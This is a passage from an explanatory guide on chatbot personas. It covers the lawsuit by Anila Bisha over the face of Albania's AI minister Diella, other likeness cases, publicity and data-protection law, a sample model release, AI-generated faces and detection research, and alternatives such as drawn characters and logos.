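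Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) describes another appearance at a conference in Berlin that October, where the avatar promised that every ministry would have trained AI teams. Rama added, half joking, that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". He also announced that she was pregnant with 83 children, by which he meant AI assistants for members of parliament. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *Giving Birth to 83 Children With My Face?* describes Bisha as "disgusted" by that announcement.

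Bisha told Shehu that she and her family had laughed at first. Then people began to address her in public as "Minister Diella", and she worried about what her double would say in parliament. She also discovered that the National Agency for Information Society, which developed the system, had made a legal filing covering her image and voice. Courthouse News' *Actor behind Albania's AI 'minister' wants her face back* calls it a patent, but patents protect inventions, so it was probably some other kind of registration. Bisha said the agency hadn't told her about the filing, and that it had affected her ability to work.

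She contacted the authorities hoping to negotiate and got no answer. In February 2026 she went to the Administrative Court in Tirana and sued the Council of Ministers, the agency, Rama and the company involved in producing the avatar. Shehu describes the company as private, but Tirana Times describes it as state-owned. She asked the court to suspend the use of her face and voice until its final ruling, and she sought €1 million in moral damages, which compensate for non-financial harm.

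Her one-year contract still had about three months to run when Rama presented the minister in September 2025. For those months, she can argue only that the use went beyond the contract's purpose, because she had agreed to be an assistant on a website, not a member of the government. Her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, says the contract's purpose was exclusive, so nobody could use her image and voice for any other product. From the end of 2025, she can also argue that her permission had expired.

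The government rejected the claim without giving a detailed explanation. Manjola Hasa, director of its Media and Information Agency, said the claim had no basis but that the court would decide who was right, according to Vox News' *The government reacts after actress Anila Bisha requested the suspension of "Diella"* (2026). Tirana Times quotes her calling the lawsuit "meaningless" while welcoming the chance to settle the matter in court.

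Bisha's complaint is about the use of her face, which went from an assistant that explained how to get a birth certificate and represented nobody in particular to a minister representing a government that many Albanians oppose. Mark Marku, who teaches journalism and communication at the University of Tirana, told Shehu, "Together with the image, you do not sell your personality." The state could argue that Diella was the same product with a new title, but that argument concerns only the software. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu there was no public evidence that the chatbot had become an autonomous decision-maker.

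In December 2025, after the appointment, a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of the agency that runs Diella, during an investigation into alleged corruption in public tenders. The investigation is legally separate from Bisha's lawsuit, but it made the association worse, because an actor who had agreed to help people find government forms was now the face of an anti-corruption project whose managers were under investigation for corruption.

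The Administrative Court scheduled a hearing on the request for a temporary suspension for 23 February 2026. It is unclear from press coverage whether the court granted the request, and there seems to have been no final judgment on Bisha's claim by early December.

Albania's Constitutional Court has also ruled on Diella, though not on Bisha's rights. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 the court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition lawmakers to the presidential decrees behind the appointment. The court found that the lawmakers lacked legal standing and that it couldn't review the disputed provisions. The decrees stayed in force, and Diella kept the title of minister. Bisha's claim doesn't depend on this ruling, because a government could have the right to appoint a virtual minister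 without having the right to use her face for it.

The state commissioned Bisha's likeness, so her position differs from a stock model's. She had a contract with the body that used her face, for one purpose and one year. The state also used her voice and movements. A stock model has usually signed a general release with a photographer and may have no contract with anyone who runs a chatbot.

Those differences give Bisha the better legal case. If she had signed a standard stock release for any lawful use, the government could have argued that the release covered a minister's avatar. A stock model's moral complaint could be just as serious, but she would have less to show a court.

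An assistant's role can change while its face stays the same. The energy company might start with Emma answering questions about bills, then let her recommend boiler insurance, and later have her defend a price rise. At each stage, the staff involved would treat the picture as an existing company asset and wouldn't see that they were making a decision about a real woman. A company can prevent this by treating each new role as a new use of the picture and having someone check it against what the model agreed to.

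### Other people who found their likeness elsewhere

Alison Chang was a teenager in Texas when her church youth counsellor photographed her and put the picture on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, under a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use. Chang herself had not agreed to any commercial use. In 2007 Virgin Mobile Australia used the picture in an advertisement with the slogan "Dump your pen friend", and Chang and her family sued.

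In *Chang v. Virgin Mobile*, a federal court in Texas dismissed the claim against the Australian company in 2009 because it had no jurisdiction over the company, so it never decided whether the company had wronged Chang. The case is still a good warning about free pictures, because the advertiser had the photographer's permission but not Chang's. A company would make the same mistake if it took a woman's picture from a photo-sharing site and used it for a chatbot called Emma without asking her.

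A photographer took Avril Nolan's picture for a magazine feature and later supplied it to Getty Images, a stock library, without a release from her. In 2013 New York State's Division of Human Rights licensed the picture for a campaign about the rights of people with HIV. It printed the words "I am positive (+)" beside the face of Nolan, who did not have HIV.

Nolan sued Getty Images, the stock photo library, and in 2014 a judge refused to dismiss the case (*Nolan v. Getty Images*). She also sued the state, and in 2018 an appeal court upheld a ruling that its advertisement had defamed her. The state had put a false first-person statement next to a recognisable photograph of her. People who knew her could think the statement was about her, even though the state hadn't named her or meant to describe her.

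A clinic's chatbot could accidentally imply that the woman in its photograph has an illness if it told a patient "I was diagnosed at your age", and her friends may recognise her. A notice that she is only a model won't protect her if a screenshot circulates without it. Even Getty Images' broad model release excludes defamatory uses, so she would not have agreed to this.

Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice artist, signed a contract. In 2021 she made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a company that sells synthetic voices, and she says she understood they were for accessibility and e-learning. In 2025 she learned that "Iona", the synthetic announcer on ScotRail's trains, used a voice made from her recordings. ReadSpeaker replied that it had already dealt with her concerns through her lawyer. ScotRail kept the voice at first but later said it would replace it.

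Potter's case resembles the stock photograph more closely than Bisha's does, because the customer dealt with a supplier. ScotRail bought a voice from ReadSpeaker, just as the energy company bought a picture from a library, and neither had to speak to the person involved. Relying on a supplier's paperwork also left ScotRail to answer passengers and journalists, whatever the contract allowed.

In April 2025 the news agency Agence France-Presse interviewed actors who had sold their likenesses to makers of AI video avatars, which customers can make say almost anything. Adam Coy, an actor in New York, had licensed his face and voice for a year for $1,000. His partner's mother later came across videos in which his avatar predicted disasters. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found himself presented as a doctor recommending dubious cures. Connor Yeates, a British actor, received £4,000 under a three-year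 contract with the company Synthesia, and his avatar later praised the military ruler of Burkina Faso.

These actors knew that they were selling avatars and still regretted it, which suggests that telling people about AI isn't enough. They couldn't foresee what the avatars would be made to say. A lawyer who spoke to AFP warned performers about contracts with broad, perpetual and irrevocable terms, and said that clients hadn't fully understood what they were signing. The actors did take the money, and some of them needed it. But a voluntary bargain can still leave one side with a risk that the other could control more easily, in this case by checking scripts before publication.

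People may also complain about a digital character that looks like them, even if the company never used their picture. Semana's *‘Akima’, actriz de ‘Cien años de soledad’, denuncia el uso ilegal* (2026) reports that the Colombian model and actor Akima found six or seven digital characters with features like hers, allegedly made for luxury brands' campaigns. She said she would explore legal action in the United States and Europe. Such a claim is harder to prove than Bisha's because there is no contract and two faces can be alike by chance.

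### Rights over a face and a voice

In the United States, the right of publicity comes mostly from state law. New York forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. California's statute covers knowingly using a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness to advertise or sell without consent, and lets the person claim at least $750 plus the profits from that use. Both laws also protect people who are not famous.

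Consent defeats such a claim, so a stock model's case depends on the release she signed. Chang and Nolan had signed nothing that covered the advertisements. Emma's model probably signed a form that covers nearly everything, and she would have to show that the company used her photograph in a way the form doesn't cover. A claim in New York also generally has to start within a year of first publication, so a model who finds her face on a chatbot two years after its launch may be too late.

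Elsewhere the protection often favours celebrities. English law gives people no general right to control the use of their image, but the singer Rihanna stopped the retailer Topshop from selling T-shirts with her photograph by arguing that buyers might think she had approved them. An unknown stock model could hardly make that argument.

Indian courts have recently acted quickly to protect film stars. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Delhi High Court Protects Personality Rights Of Actress Sonakshi Sinha* that in March 2026 the court restrained several AI platforms and online shops from using the actor's name, likeness and voice without permission. The first defendant was Character Technologies, a chatbot company. BananaIP, an Indian law firm, quotes the court as holding that unauthorised use of famous people's attributes harms their privacy and dignity as well as their income.

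The same judge had made a similar order in February for the actor Kajol. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of actress Kajol* reports that her complaint included chatbots that used her persona. Both orders are interim, so the court hasn't yet ruled on the full claims. They concern people whose faces the public already knows and don't establish that an anonymous model who signed a release could get the same protection.

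Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, whether or not the person is famous. An organisation needs a legal basis to use it, and may use it only for a specified purpose or a compatible one. Albania has aligned its law with the EU's, which is why Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that Bisha's case is essentially about personal data. Peppo considers any use beyond the agreed purpose or period a breach.

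Three legal bases could matter for an assistant's face:

1. **Contract.** An organisation may use personal data where it needs to in order to perform a contract with that person. This fits Bisha's original agreement, but only within its terms. It doesn't fit the energy company, whose contract is with the library.
2. **Consent.** It must be specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, but it ends the permission. A form that covers "any purpose" is a poor example of specific consent.
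3. **Legitimate interests.** The company weighs its reasons for using the picture against the person's interests. She can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The energy company would most likely rely on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using the photograph. If the model objected, the company would have to explain why it needed her face in particular, which is difficult when any other portrait would do. An "irrevocable" release may therefore be easier to get out of in Europe than its wording suggests. A court could still give weight to her having been paid and signed willingly, so the outcome is uncertain.

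In practice, the woman in the photograph has to find the chatbot before she can object to it, so rights that depend on her complaining are of little use if she never sees it. The photo library has a record of which customers licensed the picture, and the photographer knows her name, but usually nobody has a reason to connect the two.

Newer laws cover digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of a person's face or voice. Since January 2025, a contract term allowing such a replica has been unenforceable in New York and California if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work the person could otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a suitable lawyer nor a union represented the person.

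New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, requires modeling agencies to get a model's clear written consent before creating or using a digital replica of the model. The consent must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration. The law doesn't cover the many people in stock photographs who have no agency, but an ordinary release leaves out roughly the same four details.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act has protected people's voices as well as their likenesses since July 2024. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give everyone a right over digital replicas of themselves and cap licences granted by adults at ten years. Denmark's government proposed a comparable right in 2025 as part of copyright law. The EU's AI Act requires deepfakes to be labelled, which informs the audience but doesn't give the person shown a veto.

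For the woman in Emma's photograph, the result depends a good deal on whether the company leaves the picture still or makes it talk:

| Type of law | Still portrait | Animated, speaking version |
|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity (New York, California) | A broad release probably defeats her claim, unless the chatbot's words defame her | Depends on whether the release covers new speech and movement |
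| Data protection (EU) | She can probably object, if she finds out | She can object, and the new purpose is harder to justify |
| Limits on replica contracts (New York, California) | Do not apply, because a photograph is not a replica | May make a vague term unenforceable if she had no lawyer or union |

### Getty Images' release for AI uses

In March 2022, before most people had used a language model, Getty Images introduced an enhanced model release, developed with the Digital Media Licensing Association, a trade body for picture libraries. Models who sign it give explicit permission for their images, and the biometric information in them, to be used in AI and machine learning.

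Such a form exists partly because of privacy laws on biometric data. Illinois, for example, requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people have sued over scans that companies made from photographs. A developer who trains a face-recognition system on stock pictures therefore needs more than the usual permission to publish them.

The enhanced release is an improvement because it tells models about a use that older forms did not spell out. But it mainly concerns pictures as data for software to analyse. A woman could agree to that but object to being the face of Emma, or the reverse. Training mixes her picture with millions of others, so hardly anyone will connect the result with her, whereas an assistant's portrait shows her alone, under another name, next to statements a machine has just generated. A single tick-box for "AI uses"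 would not distinguish between the two.

### What a fair release for an assistant would contain

A company that commissions its own picture can do better than either form. The following points answer the problems in the cases above, and a lawyer would need to adapt them to the country:

1. The company will use one still portrait beside the chat window of a named assistant, on the websites and apps listed in the release.
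2. The assistant will be called Emma. The company will not use the model's own name, and will state next to the portrait that it shows a model and that software writes the replies.
3. The assistant will not claim to be the model or invent a life story, illness or political opinion for itself. The company will test for this before launch and correct any failure that the model reports within two working days.
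4. The company will not use the portrait for subjects that the model has excluded. The form should list examples, such as debt, sexual health, gambling and immigration, and let her decide on each.
5. Animation, a synthetic voice and any training on her face each need a separate signature and a separate fee.
6. A new role needs new consent. This includes a move from answering questions to selling, a use by another company and any use that makes the assistant speak for a government or a party.
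7. The permission lasts two years. The company will remove the portrait within 30 days of the end unless both sides renew.
8. The model receives a fee for the two years and another for each renewal.
9. The model may withdraw on 60 days' notice, and will return the part of the fee that covers the unused time. If she receives threats or the company breaks these terms, it will take the portrait down at once and she will keep the fee.
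10. The company will not register her face or voice as a trademark, design or other property.
11. The company will pay the model's reasonable legal costs if somebody makes a claim against her because of what the assistant wrote.
12. The company will give her a link to the assistant and the name of a person who can remove the portrait.

The sixth and tenth points would have covered most of Bisha's complaint. The third is the hardest to meet because nobody can guarantee every sentence a language model writes, so it requires testing and quick correction, which a company can deliver.

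Businesses will object most to the right to withdraw. A model might use it to demand more money just as customers have got used to her face. The notice period gives the company time to find somebody else, and having to return part of the fee discourages frivolous withdrawals. If losing one portrait would seriously damage a company, it has probably let that portrait become its brand, and it should pay for a longer term.

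A stock library can't easily offer these terms, because a release signed at the shoot can't name the assistant or the subjects it will cover. Libraries could still ask models whether their pictures may be used as the face of a chatbot, and mark the pictures of those who say yes. Buyers could then choose a model who had agreed over one who was never asked.

Until libraries do this, a company that has already chosen a stock photograph can ask the library or the photographer to pass on a short message to the model. The company should tell her what the assistant does, where it appears and how she can object. Some photographers won't answer, and some models will be impossible to trace. If no reply comes, the company has good reason to use something else when the assistant will talk about a sensitive subject or the picture will move and speak. It could reasonably go ahead without a reply for a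 small, labelled portrait on a page about deliveries, and take the picture down if she complains.

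## Choosing something other than a stock photograph of a person

A company that can't reach the woman in its stock photograph can choose a picture with no real person in it. It could use a face made by an AI model, a stock picture of a robot or a brain, a drawn character, or a plain logo. Each of these solves some of the photograph's problems and leaves others, so the company should ask the same four questions about all of them:

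- Will the picture mislead users about who is answering, or about what the assistant can do?
- Does it use the likeness of somebody who hasn't agreed?
- What does it imply about gender and race?
- What will it cost in licences, legal risk and upkeep?

### How a model makes a face

A generated face looks like a photograph but comes from an AI model, and its makers mean it to show no existing person. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, describe an older method, the generative adversarial network, which sets two programs against each other:

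1. The generator produces a picture, which at first is only random dots.
2. The discriminator, which has access to photographs of real faces, judges whether the picture is one of them.
3. The generator uses the result to improve its next attempt.
4. The two programs repeat this until the discriminator can't tell the generator's faces from real ones.

Many newer tools use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in small steps and can follow a written description. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, point out that users of the older generators typically couldn't specify a face's gender or background, while ChatGPT users can. A company can now type "friendly young woman in a headset" and get a picture much like the usual stock photograph.

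Both methods need photographs of real people. StyleGAN2, an older and widely studied generator, was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of Flickr portraits. A licence from whoever uploaded a portrait doesn't show that the person in it agreed, as Alison Chang found when Virgin Mobile used her picture from Flickr. Kramer and colleagues used DALL·E through ChatGPT, and note that it was trained on pictures and captions from the internet but that the details aren't public. A supplier could avoid the problem by training only on photographs of people who had signed a release for that purpose.

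### Whether people can tell

Nightingale and Farid tested whether people could tell faces generated by StyleGAN2 from real ones, using 400 of each, matched for age, race, gender and general appearance. In their first experiment, 315 people were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people received training and feedback on each answer, and were right only 59% of the time.

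In a third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy faces looked from 1 to 7, and the generated faces scored 7.7% higher on average than the real ones, or about a third of a point. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, the researchers suggest that generated faces resemble average faces, which people tend to trust. Smiles don't explain the result, because more of the real faces were smiling. But a trustworthy-looking face doesn't necessarily make people believe a chatbot's answers, and the ten-country experiment with GPT-4o found no overall gain in trust from humanlike design.

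Later studies differ in how often people recognised generated faces. In a study by Kramer and colleagues, 110 people recognised only about 20% of new faces made with ChatGPT as computer-generated. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people aged 18 to 30 saw real faces and faces from Adobe's Firefly for less than three seconds each and classified 65.5% correctly. Accuracy was highest, at 85.2%, in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), in which 1,664 people judged real portraits and portraits from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3.

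Differences in method probably explain much of this range. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of each generated face to match a real photograph, which may have hidden useful clues. Kim and Kim's more successful participants often relied on skin texture or a painting-like look. Also, two-thirds of the portraits in their collection were generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time could have scored well above half.

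Even the highest detection rate would give a company's customers limited protection. The participants were looking for fakes, while a customer trying to find a missing parcel isn't examining the chatbot's face. Ivory and colleagues warn that detection may be much lower outside experiments for this reason. A company also needs only one face, so its designers can look through fifty and pick the most convincing.

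Older people using phones are the most likely to be wrong. In Kim and Kim's study, accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or roughly 24 points across a 40-year age gap. On computers the decline was less than half as steep.

A customer who notices that Sophie's portrait is artificial may still assume that a shy employee chose it and is writing the replies. The company therefore needs a label that says software writes them.

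In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that people process such labels. They recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and generated faces, some with true or false labels about their origin. The brain signals they measured didn't differ between real and generated faces, although they had chosen generated faces that online raters tended to recognise as artificial. Labels changed the signals, and people looked at labelled faces in more, shorter glances. This supports putting the label beside the portrait, though people in a laboratory may pay more attention to labels than customers do.

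### Generated faces that resemble somebody

A generated face can resemble a real person because the model has copied someone from its training photographs. *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) showed this with a generator trained on several photographs of each person. Some of the faces it produced were plainly those people in other poses. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) found more examples in all six collections of generated faces it examined, which came from both older generators and diffusion models.

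These studies searched for the worst cases, so they don't show how often copying happens. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) describes a broader study, in which Tinsley and colleagues compared 69,372 faces from StyleGAN2 with 57,094 real portraits, using five face-recognition programs. They found a little copying, though the programs didn't always agree. A company that picks one generated face is therefore unlikely to pick a copy, but it can't be certain.

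A generated face can also resemble a stranger by chance. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) explains that models trained on images of many different people often produce average-looking faces. Such a face has few features that identify anyone in particular, but it may remind many people of somebody they know.

Bariach and colleagues define a likeness as a picture that identifies a person well enough to make viewers wonder whether it shows that person. They base this partly on lawsuits about look-alikes, such as the singer Ariana Grande's suit against the clothing company Forever 21 over a model who resembled her and had similar clothes and hair. They conclude that such claims have rested on both possible confusion and an intention to cause it.

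An unknown woman who happens to look like Sophie would struggle to show that the company intended the resemblance. A company that asked its image tool for "someone like" a famous actor would have put that intention in writing. A complaint also changes the company's position, because it then knows about the resemblance and is choosing to keep the picture. The company should run a reverse image search before launch, keep the prompt or the supplier's record, and replace the face if somebody reasonably objects.

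### What Generated Photos allows and promises

Generated Photos sells ready-made generated faces. Its *Terms and Conditions* allow paying customers to use a face in the design of a website or app, which probably covers a small portrait in a chat window. But customers need written consent for "synthetic personas" in which the face is a main element. The terms list metaverse avatars and virtual influencers as examples, and the clause may cover only products for resale, so it isn't clear whether it includes a chatbot. If there is doubt about whether the face is the main element, the terms treat it as one, so a company should ask Generated Photos before it launches Sophie.

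The supplier's terms also require written consent to use a face in a logo, a trademark or a paid advertising campaign. Customers may not use a face to provide medical advice, which rules out many clinics' assistants. With an ordinary subscription, they may use each face in only one project. A company that gets faces through the supplier's automatic connection must stop using them within three days of cancelling.

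Generated Photos also sells exclusivity for a face, at three subscription credits or double the bulk price. It then removes the face from its website, but customers who have already downloaded it may keep using it. This is still far cheaper than hiring a photographer, and it reduces the chance that a clinic and an energy company will use the same face for their chatbots.

The terms offer much less protection if a real person complains. Generated Photos supplies its pictures "as is", doesn't promise that they infringe nobody's rights, and limits its liability to the price of the licence. It also makes the customer responsible for deciding whether a release is needed and for getting one. A customer can't get a release from a person whom neither side can identify. Getty Images, by contrast, promises that its unaltered, non-editorial pictures don't violate the rights of the people in them. Under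 these terms, a company takes a greater legal risk with a generated face than with a photograph of a model who signed a release.

### Whether removing the model removes the wrong

Using a stock photograph for Sophie can wrong the woman in it, the customers who take her for an employee, and women in general if it presents them as natural servants. A generated face helps most with the wrong to the woman in the photograph, because there is no model who could discover that her face has been used to recommend boiler insurance for five years, or whose friends could see her picture next to an invented illness.

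Critics can reply that the company has only shifted the wrong onto other people. It now relies on thousands of people whose photographs trained a model, many of whom may have signed no release and received no payment, whereas the woman in the stock photograph had signed a broad release and been paid for the session. Defenders answer that each person contributed almost nothing and can't recognise herself in the generated face.

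Defenders of AI-generated faces are right that they avoid the harms that depend on someone being recognised, unless the model has copied a training photograph. Their case is weaker on consent and payment. Small uses of many people's photographs can add up, just as a bank that takes a penny from each of a million accounts has taken £10,000, even if no customer notices. Stock models and photographers may also lose work to a system that learned from pictures like theirs.

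Replacing the stock photograph with a generated face leaves customers no better off, because the picture still suggests that a woman is typing. In the EU, the company may also have to label the portrait itself as a deepfake, so the change may raise more awkward questions than it avoids.

The message about women also stays the same with a generated face, and may get worse, since the company can now choose every feature. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026), 54 people rated faces from Generated Photos more attractive than real ones, at 4.58 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale. The real faces belonged to volunteers in a research collection, so the gap might be smaller with professional models. Still, choosing an unusually pretty, endlessly patient woman from a menu strengthens the objection to feminine assistants.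 A gender-neutral face may not help much, since users may still see a man or a woman.

Generated faces may raise a further problem with race. Mitrevska and colleagues cite research in which people judged White generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people, probably because White faces dominated the training data. Ivory and colleagues did not find this for generated faces in general. If the earlier result holds for some generators, a White Sophie would mislead more customers than a Black or Asian one from the same tool.

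Using a generated face instead of a stock photograph removes the victim who is easiest to identify, the model. That is a good reason to use one if the company is worried only about her consent, but not if it is worried about misleading customers or repeating a stereotype. Without a model, there is also no longer the one person outside the company who might have found the chatbot and complained about what it wrote.

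### Robots and glowing brains

Searching a stock library for "artificial intelligence" brings up white plastic robots, blue brains full of circuits, and a robot's finger reaching for a human hand as in Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. Some philosophers of technology call these pictures a blind spot in AI ethics, because scholars in the field write about what AI systems do but rarely about the pictures that represent them, including those on their own book covers.

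They argue that people's expectations affect which technologies they build and accept, and that pictures help form those expectations. A brain dissolving into circuits shows something that nobody has built, so it is inaccurate by the usual standard of science communication. But accuracy can't be the only standard, because AI is hard to draw and most people would learn very little from a picture of computer code. Their deeper complaint is that the usual pictures reduce the subject to humans against machines, which gives non-experts little to discuss or disagree about.

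In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal object to what the pictures imply about race. They argue that stock images, humanoid robots, virtual assistants and films mostly portray intelligent machines as White, and that the more human the machines look, the more European their features are. They offer three explanations: the makers mostly work among White people, Western culture associates intelligence and power with White people, and a White robot servant lets its owner imagine a life of ease without people of colour. They describe their method as interpretive, so these explanations are not measured causes.

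Cave and Dihal cite an experiment suggesting that many people see a robot's colour as a sign of its race, and not just as the colour of an appliance. Researchers changed the colour of a small robot to match White or Black skin and asked people what race it was, with "does not apply" as one of the answers. Between 53% and 70% gave the race that matched the colour, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". The question may have prompted some people to name a race, though they were free to reject it.

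Changing the robot's colour wouldn't solve the problem. In another study that Cave and Dihal describe, Black and Asian female robots received more than twice as many dehumanising comments as a White one. Giving an obedient assistant dark skin might also add a racial message to the one about service. A company can avoid choosing a skin colour by using an envelope or a speech bubble instead.

The non-profit project Better Images of AI (2023), which finds and makes alternatives to pictures of sentient robots, warns that such pictures exaggerate what AI can do, suggest robots where there are none, and hide the people responsible for the system. Its advice applies more strongly to a newspaper article than to a chat window, where few customers will think a physical robot is typing. A picture of a robot has an advantage in a chat window, because it shows customers at once that a machine is answering.

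The warning about exaggeration does apply to chatbots. A glowing brain is a poor fit for software that can only track parcels, and it may lead people to expect more than the software can do. A simple drawing of a robot's head gives the same information about who is answering and raises expectations less. Stock pictures of robots don't require a model release, but most of the usual licence limits still apply, including those on logos.

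### Drawn characters and abstract marks

In October 2025, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated face called Mico. The Star's *Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed* (2025) describes it as a floating cartoon shaped like a blob or a flame that changed colour, danced, and put on glasses in study mode. Users could turn it off. It had no obvious sex, race or age, and nobody could mistake it for an employee.

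Microsoft said Mico would make voice conversations feel more natural, and called it "expressive, customizable, and warm". Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive, told the Associated Press that the company wanted neither a faceless assistant nor the "AI girlfriends" some competitors offered. He said the design shouldn't flatter users or draw them into longer sessions.

A blob can still affect people's feelings. Andreou said that users would see Mico's face change when they talked about something sad, and called it a companion "that you can really feel". This is hard to reconcile with the promise not to prolong conversations, because a sympathetic face gives people a reason to keep talking. Schwitzgebel's objection to designs that prompt misplaced concern applies to Mico too, although it doesn't look human. A still drawing in the corner of a shop's website raises this problem far less.

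Microsoft began removing Mico from Copilot's voice conversations in August 2026, less than a year after its launch. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* explain that Mico will continue as a tutor because lessons give it more to react to. The company told users that their saved colours and looks wouldn't carry over and suggested taking a screenshot of them.

GeekWire's *Farewell Mico* is less flattering. It presents Mico as part of a failed attempt to win users from ChatGPT with warmth and personality, and reports that Andreou, by then in charge of Copilot, wanted it to concentrate on "real work". It also lists Mico among Microsoft's retired characters, including Clippy, the paper clip that from 1997 offered unwanted help with writing letters. Neither account gives the number of people who used Mico or liked it, so its removal is weak evidence about drawn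 characters in general. The removal does show that an animated character needs continuing work, and that a company may drop it when its strategy changes.

Clippy failed more because of how it behaved than how it looked. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Associated Press that it was badly attuned to what users needed. A company that replaces Sophie with a cheerful parcel should therefore keep the chatbot from interrupting people.

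Drawing a character doesn't automatically remove gender. The cartoon woman in Crolic's study needed no model but kept the stereotype. The company should also have a written contract with the illustrator that gives it the rights it needs, including the right to alter the character and use it as a trademark.

An abstract mark is simpler, and a company can use its own logo, which it has usually paid for already. Reimer thinks that experienced users of coding tools may prefer an assistant that behaves like a machine, while people who distrust machines may do better with something a little more human. This is one expert's opinion, and Crolic's results for sad customers are the clearest support for the second half. A logo's weakness is that employees also answer messages under it, so customers can't tell from the logo that they are talking to software.

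### Scores for each option

These scores are judgements, and they assume that the company puts a clear AI label beside the picture and doesn't give the assistant a human first name.

| Option | Misleading users | Using a likeness | Gender and race | Rights and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photograph of a person | Poor: the picture contradicts the label | Mixed: the model signed a release, but perhaps not with a chatbot in mind | Poor: usually repeats the smiling woman in a headset | Mixed: cheap, with limits on logos, animation and sensitive subjects |
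| Generated face | Poor: suggests a person just as strongly | Mixed: no model, but unknown training photographs and a small risk of resemblance | Poor: the company can order the stereotype exactly | Mixed: cheap and sometimes exclusive, but with little protection against claims |
| Stock picture of a humanoid robot or brain | Mixed: clearly a machine, but exaggerates its abilities | Good: shows nobody | Mixed: robots often look White, while brains avoid the problem | Mixed: cheap, but other companies can use it and logos are restricted |
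| Drawn woman or man | Mixed: less like a staff portrait, but still a person | Good: unless the artist copied somebody | Poor: keeps the gender and usually a race | Mixed: costs more at first, but the company can own it |
| Drawn object or creature | Good: hard to mistake for an employee | Good: shows nobody | Good: unless its voice or manner adds a gender | Mixed: a still drawing needs little work, an animated one a lot |
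| Company logo or abstract mark | Good: suggests no person, though it depends on the label to identify the software | Good: shows nobody | Good: has no face or body | Good: the company usually owns it already |

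## Testing whether a persona misleads people

The scores for photographs, drawings and logos are general judgements. A company can check them on its own users, with volunteers before release and then in real chats. A questionnaire about trust can't show whether a persona misleads anyone, though it is cheap and easy to run and many companies would start with one.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

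A persona misleads people if it causes them to believe something false about the assistant or to act on advice they should have rejected. People can be misled in both ways and still feel satisfied. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. They argue that trust ratings don't show whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

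Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. In one experiment, the adviser was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. Participants who never saw the correct answers gave in 48% of the time to the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% of the time to the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. They also didn't rate the two advisers detectably differently on reliability, though they did on deceptiveness.

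Customers may not find out for weeks that a chatbot's advice about a refund was wrong. Until then, they could give a high trust score to either a good assistant or a bad one.

### What to ask and what to count

**Who users think is answering.** After the chat, the company can ask "Who wrote the replies?" and offer "an employee", "software", "both" and "not sure". Asking beforehand would prompt people to wonder whether they were talking to software. In another of Jones's experiments, nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and 94% of those who talked with an AI identified it correctly. But 53% of those who talked with a human also said it was an AI, so some of the correct answers may have come from general suspicion. A company that also has staff on live chat should ask the customers who talked with them the same question.

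Chat logs provide a second check. *RealityTest* (2026) separates direct questions, such as "Are you AI or human?", from questions that probe the assistant's background or experience without mentioning machines. "Are you in the Leeds office?" is the second kind, and a search for words like "bot" would miss it. Before release, the company can also check that Sophie answers direct questions truthfully by using *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), a collection made to help chatbots recognise them.

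Before typing anything, volunteers can look at the chat window and tick the tasks they think the assistant can do. If half of the listed tasks are impossible for it, the number of impossible tasks they tick measures how much the picture leads them to overestimate it.

*I, chatbot!* (Pizzi, Vannucci and colleagues, 2023) examines how a chatbot's human features and gaze direction affect people's willingness to disclose personal information. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to such a chatbot even when they knew it wasn't human. The experiment had only 22 participants, but it is a reason to count disclosures separately from mistaken beliefs. The company can count how often users volunteer details about health, money or family without storing the details. A clinic may want patients to say more,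 but a parcel service has no use for such information.

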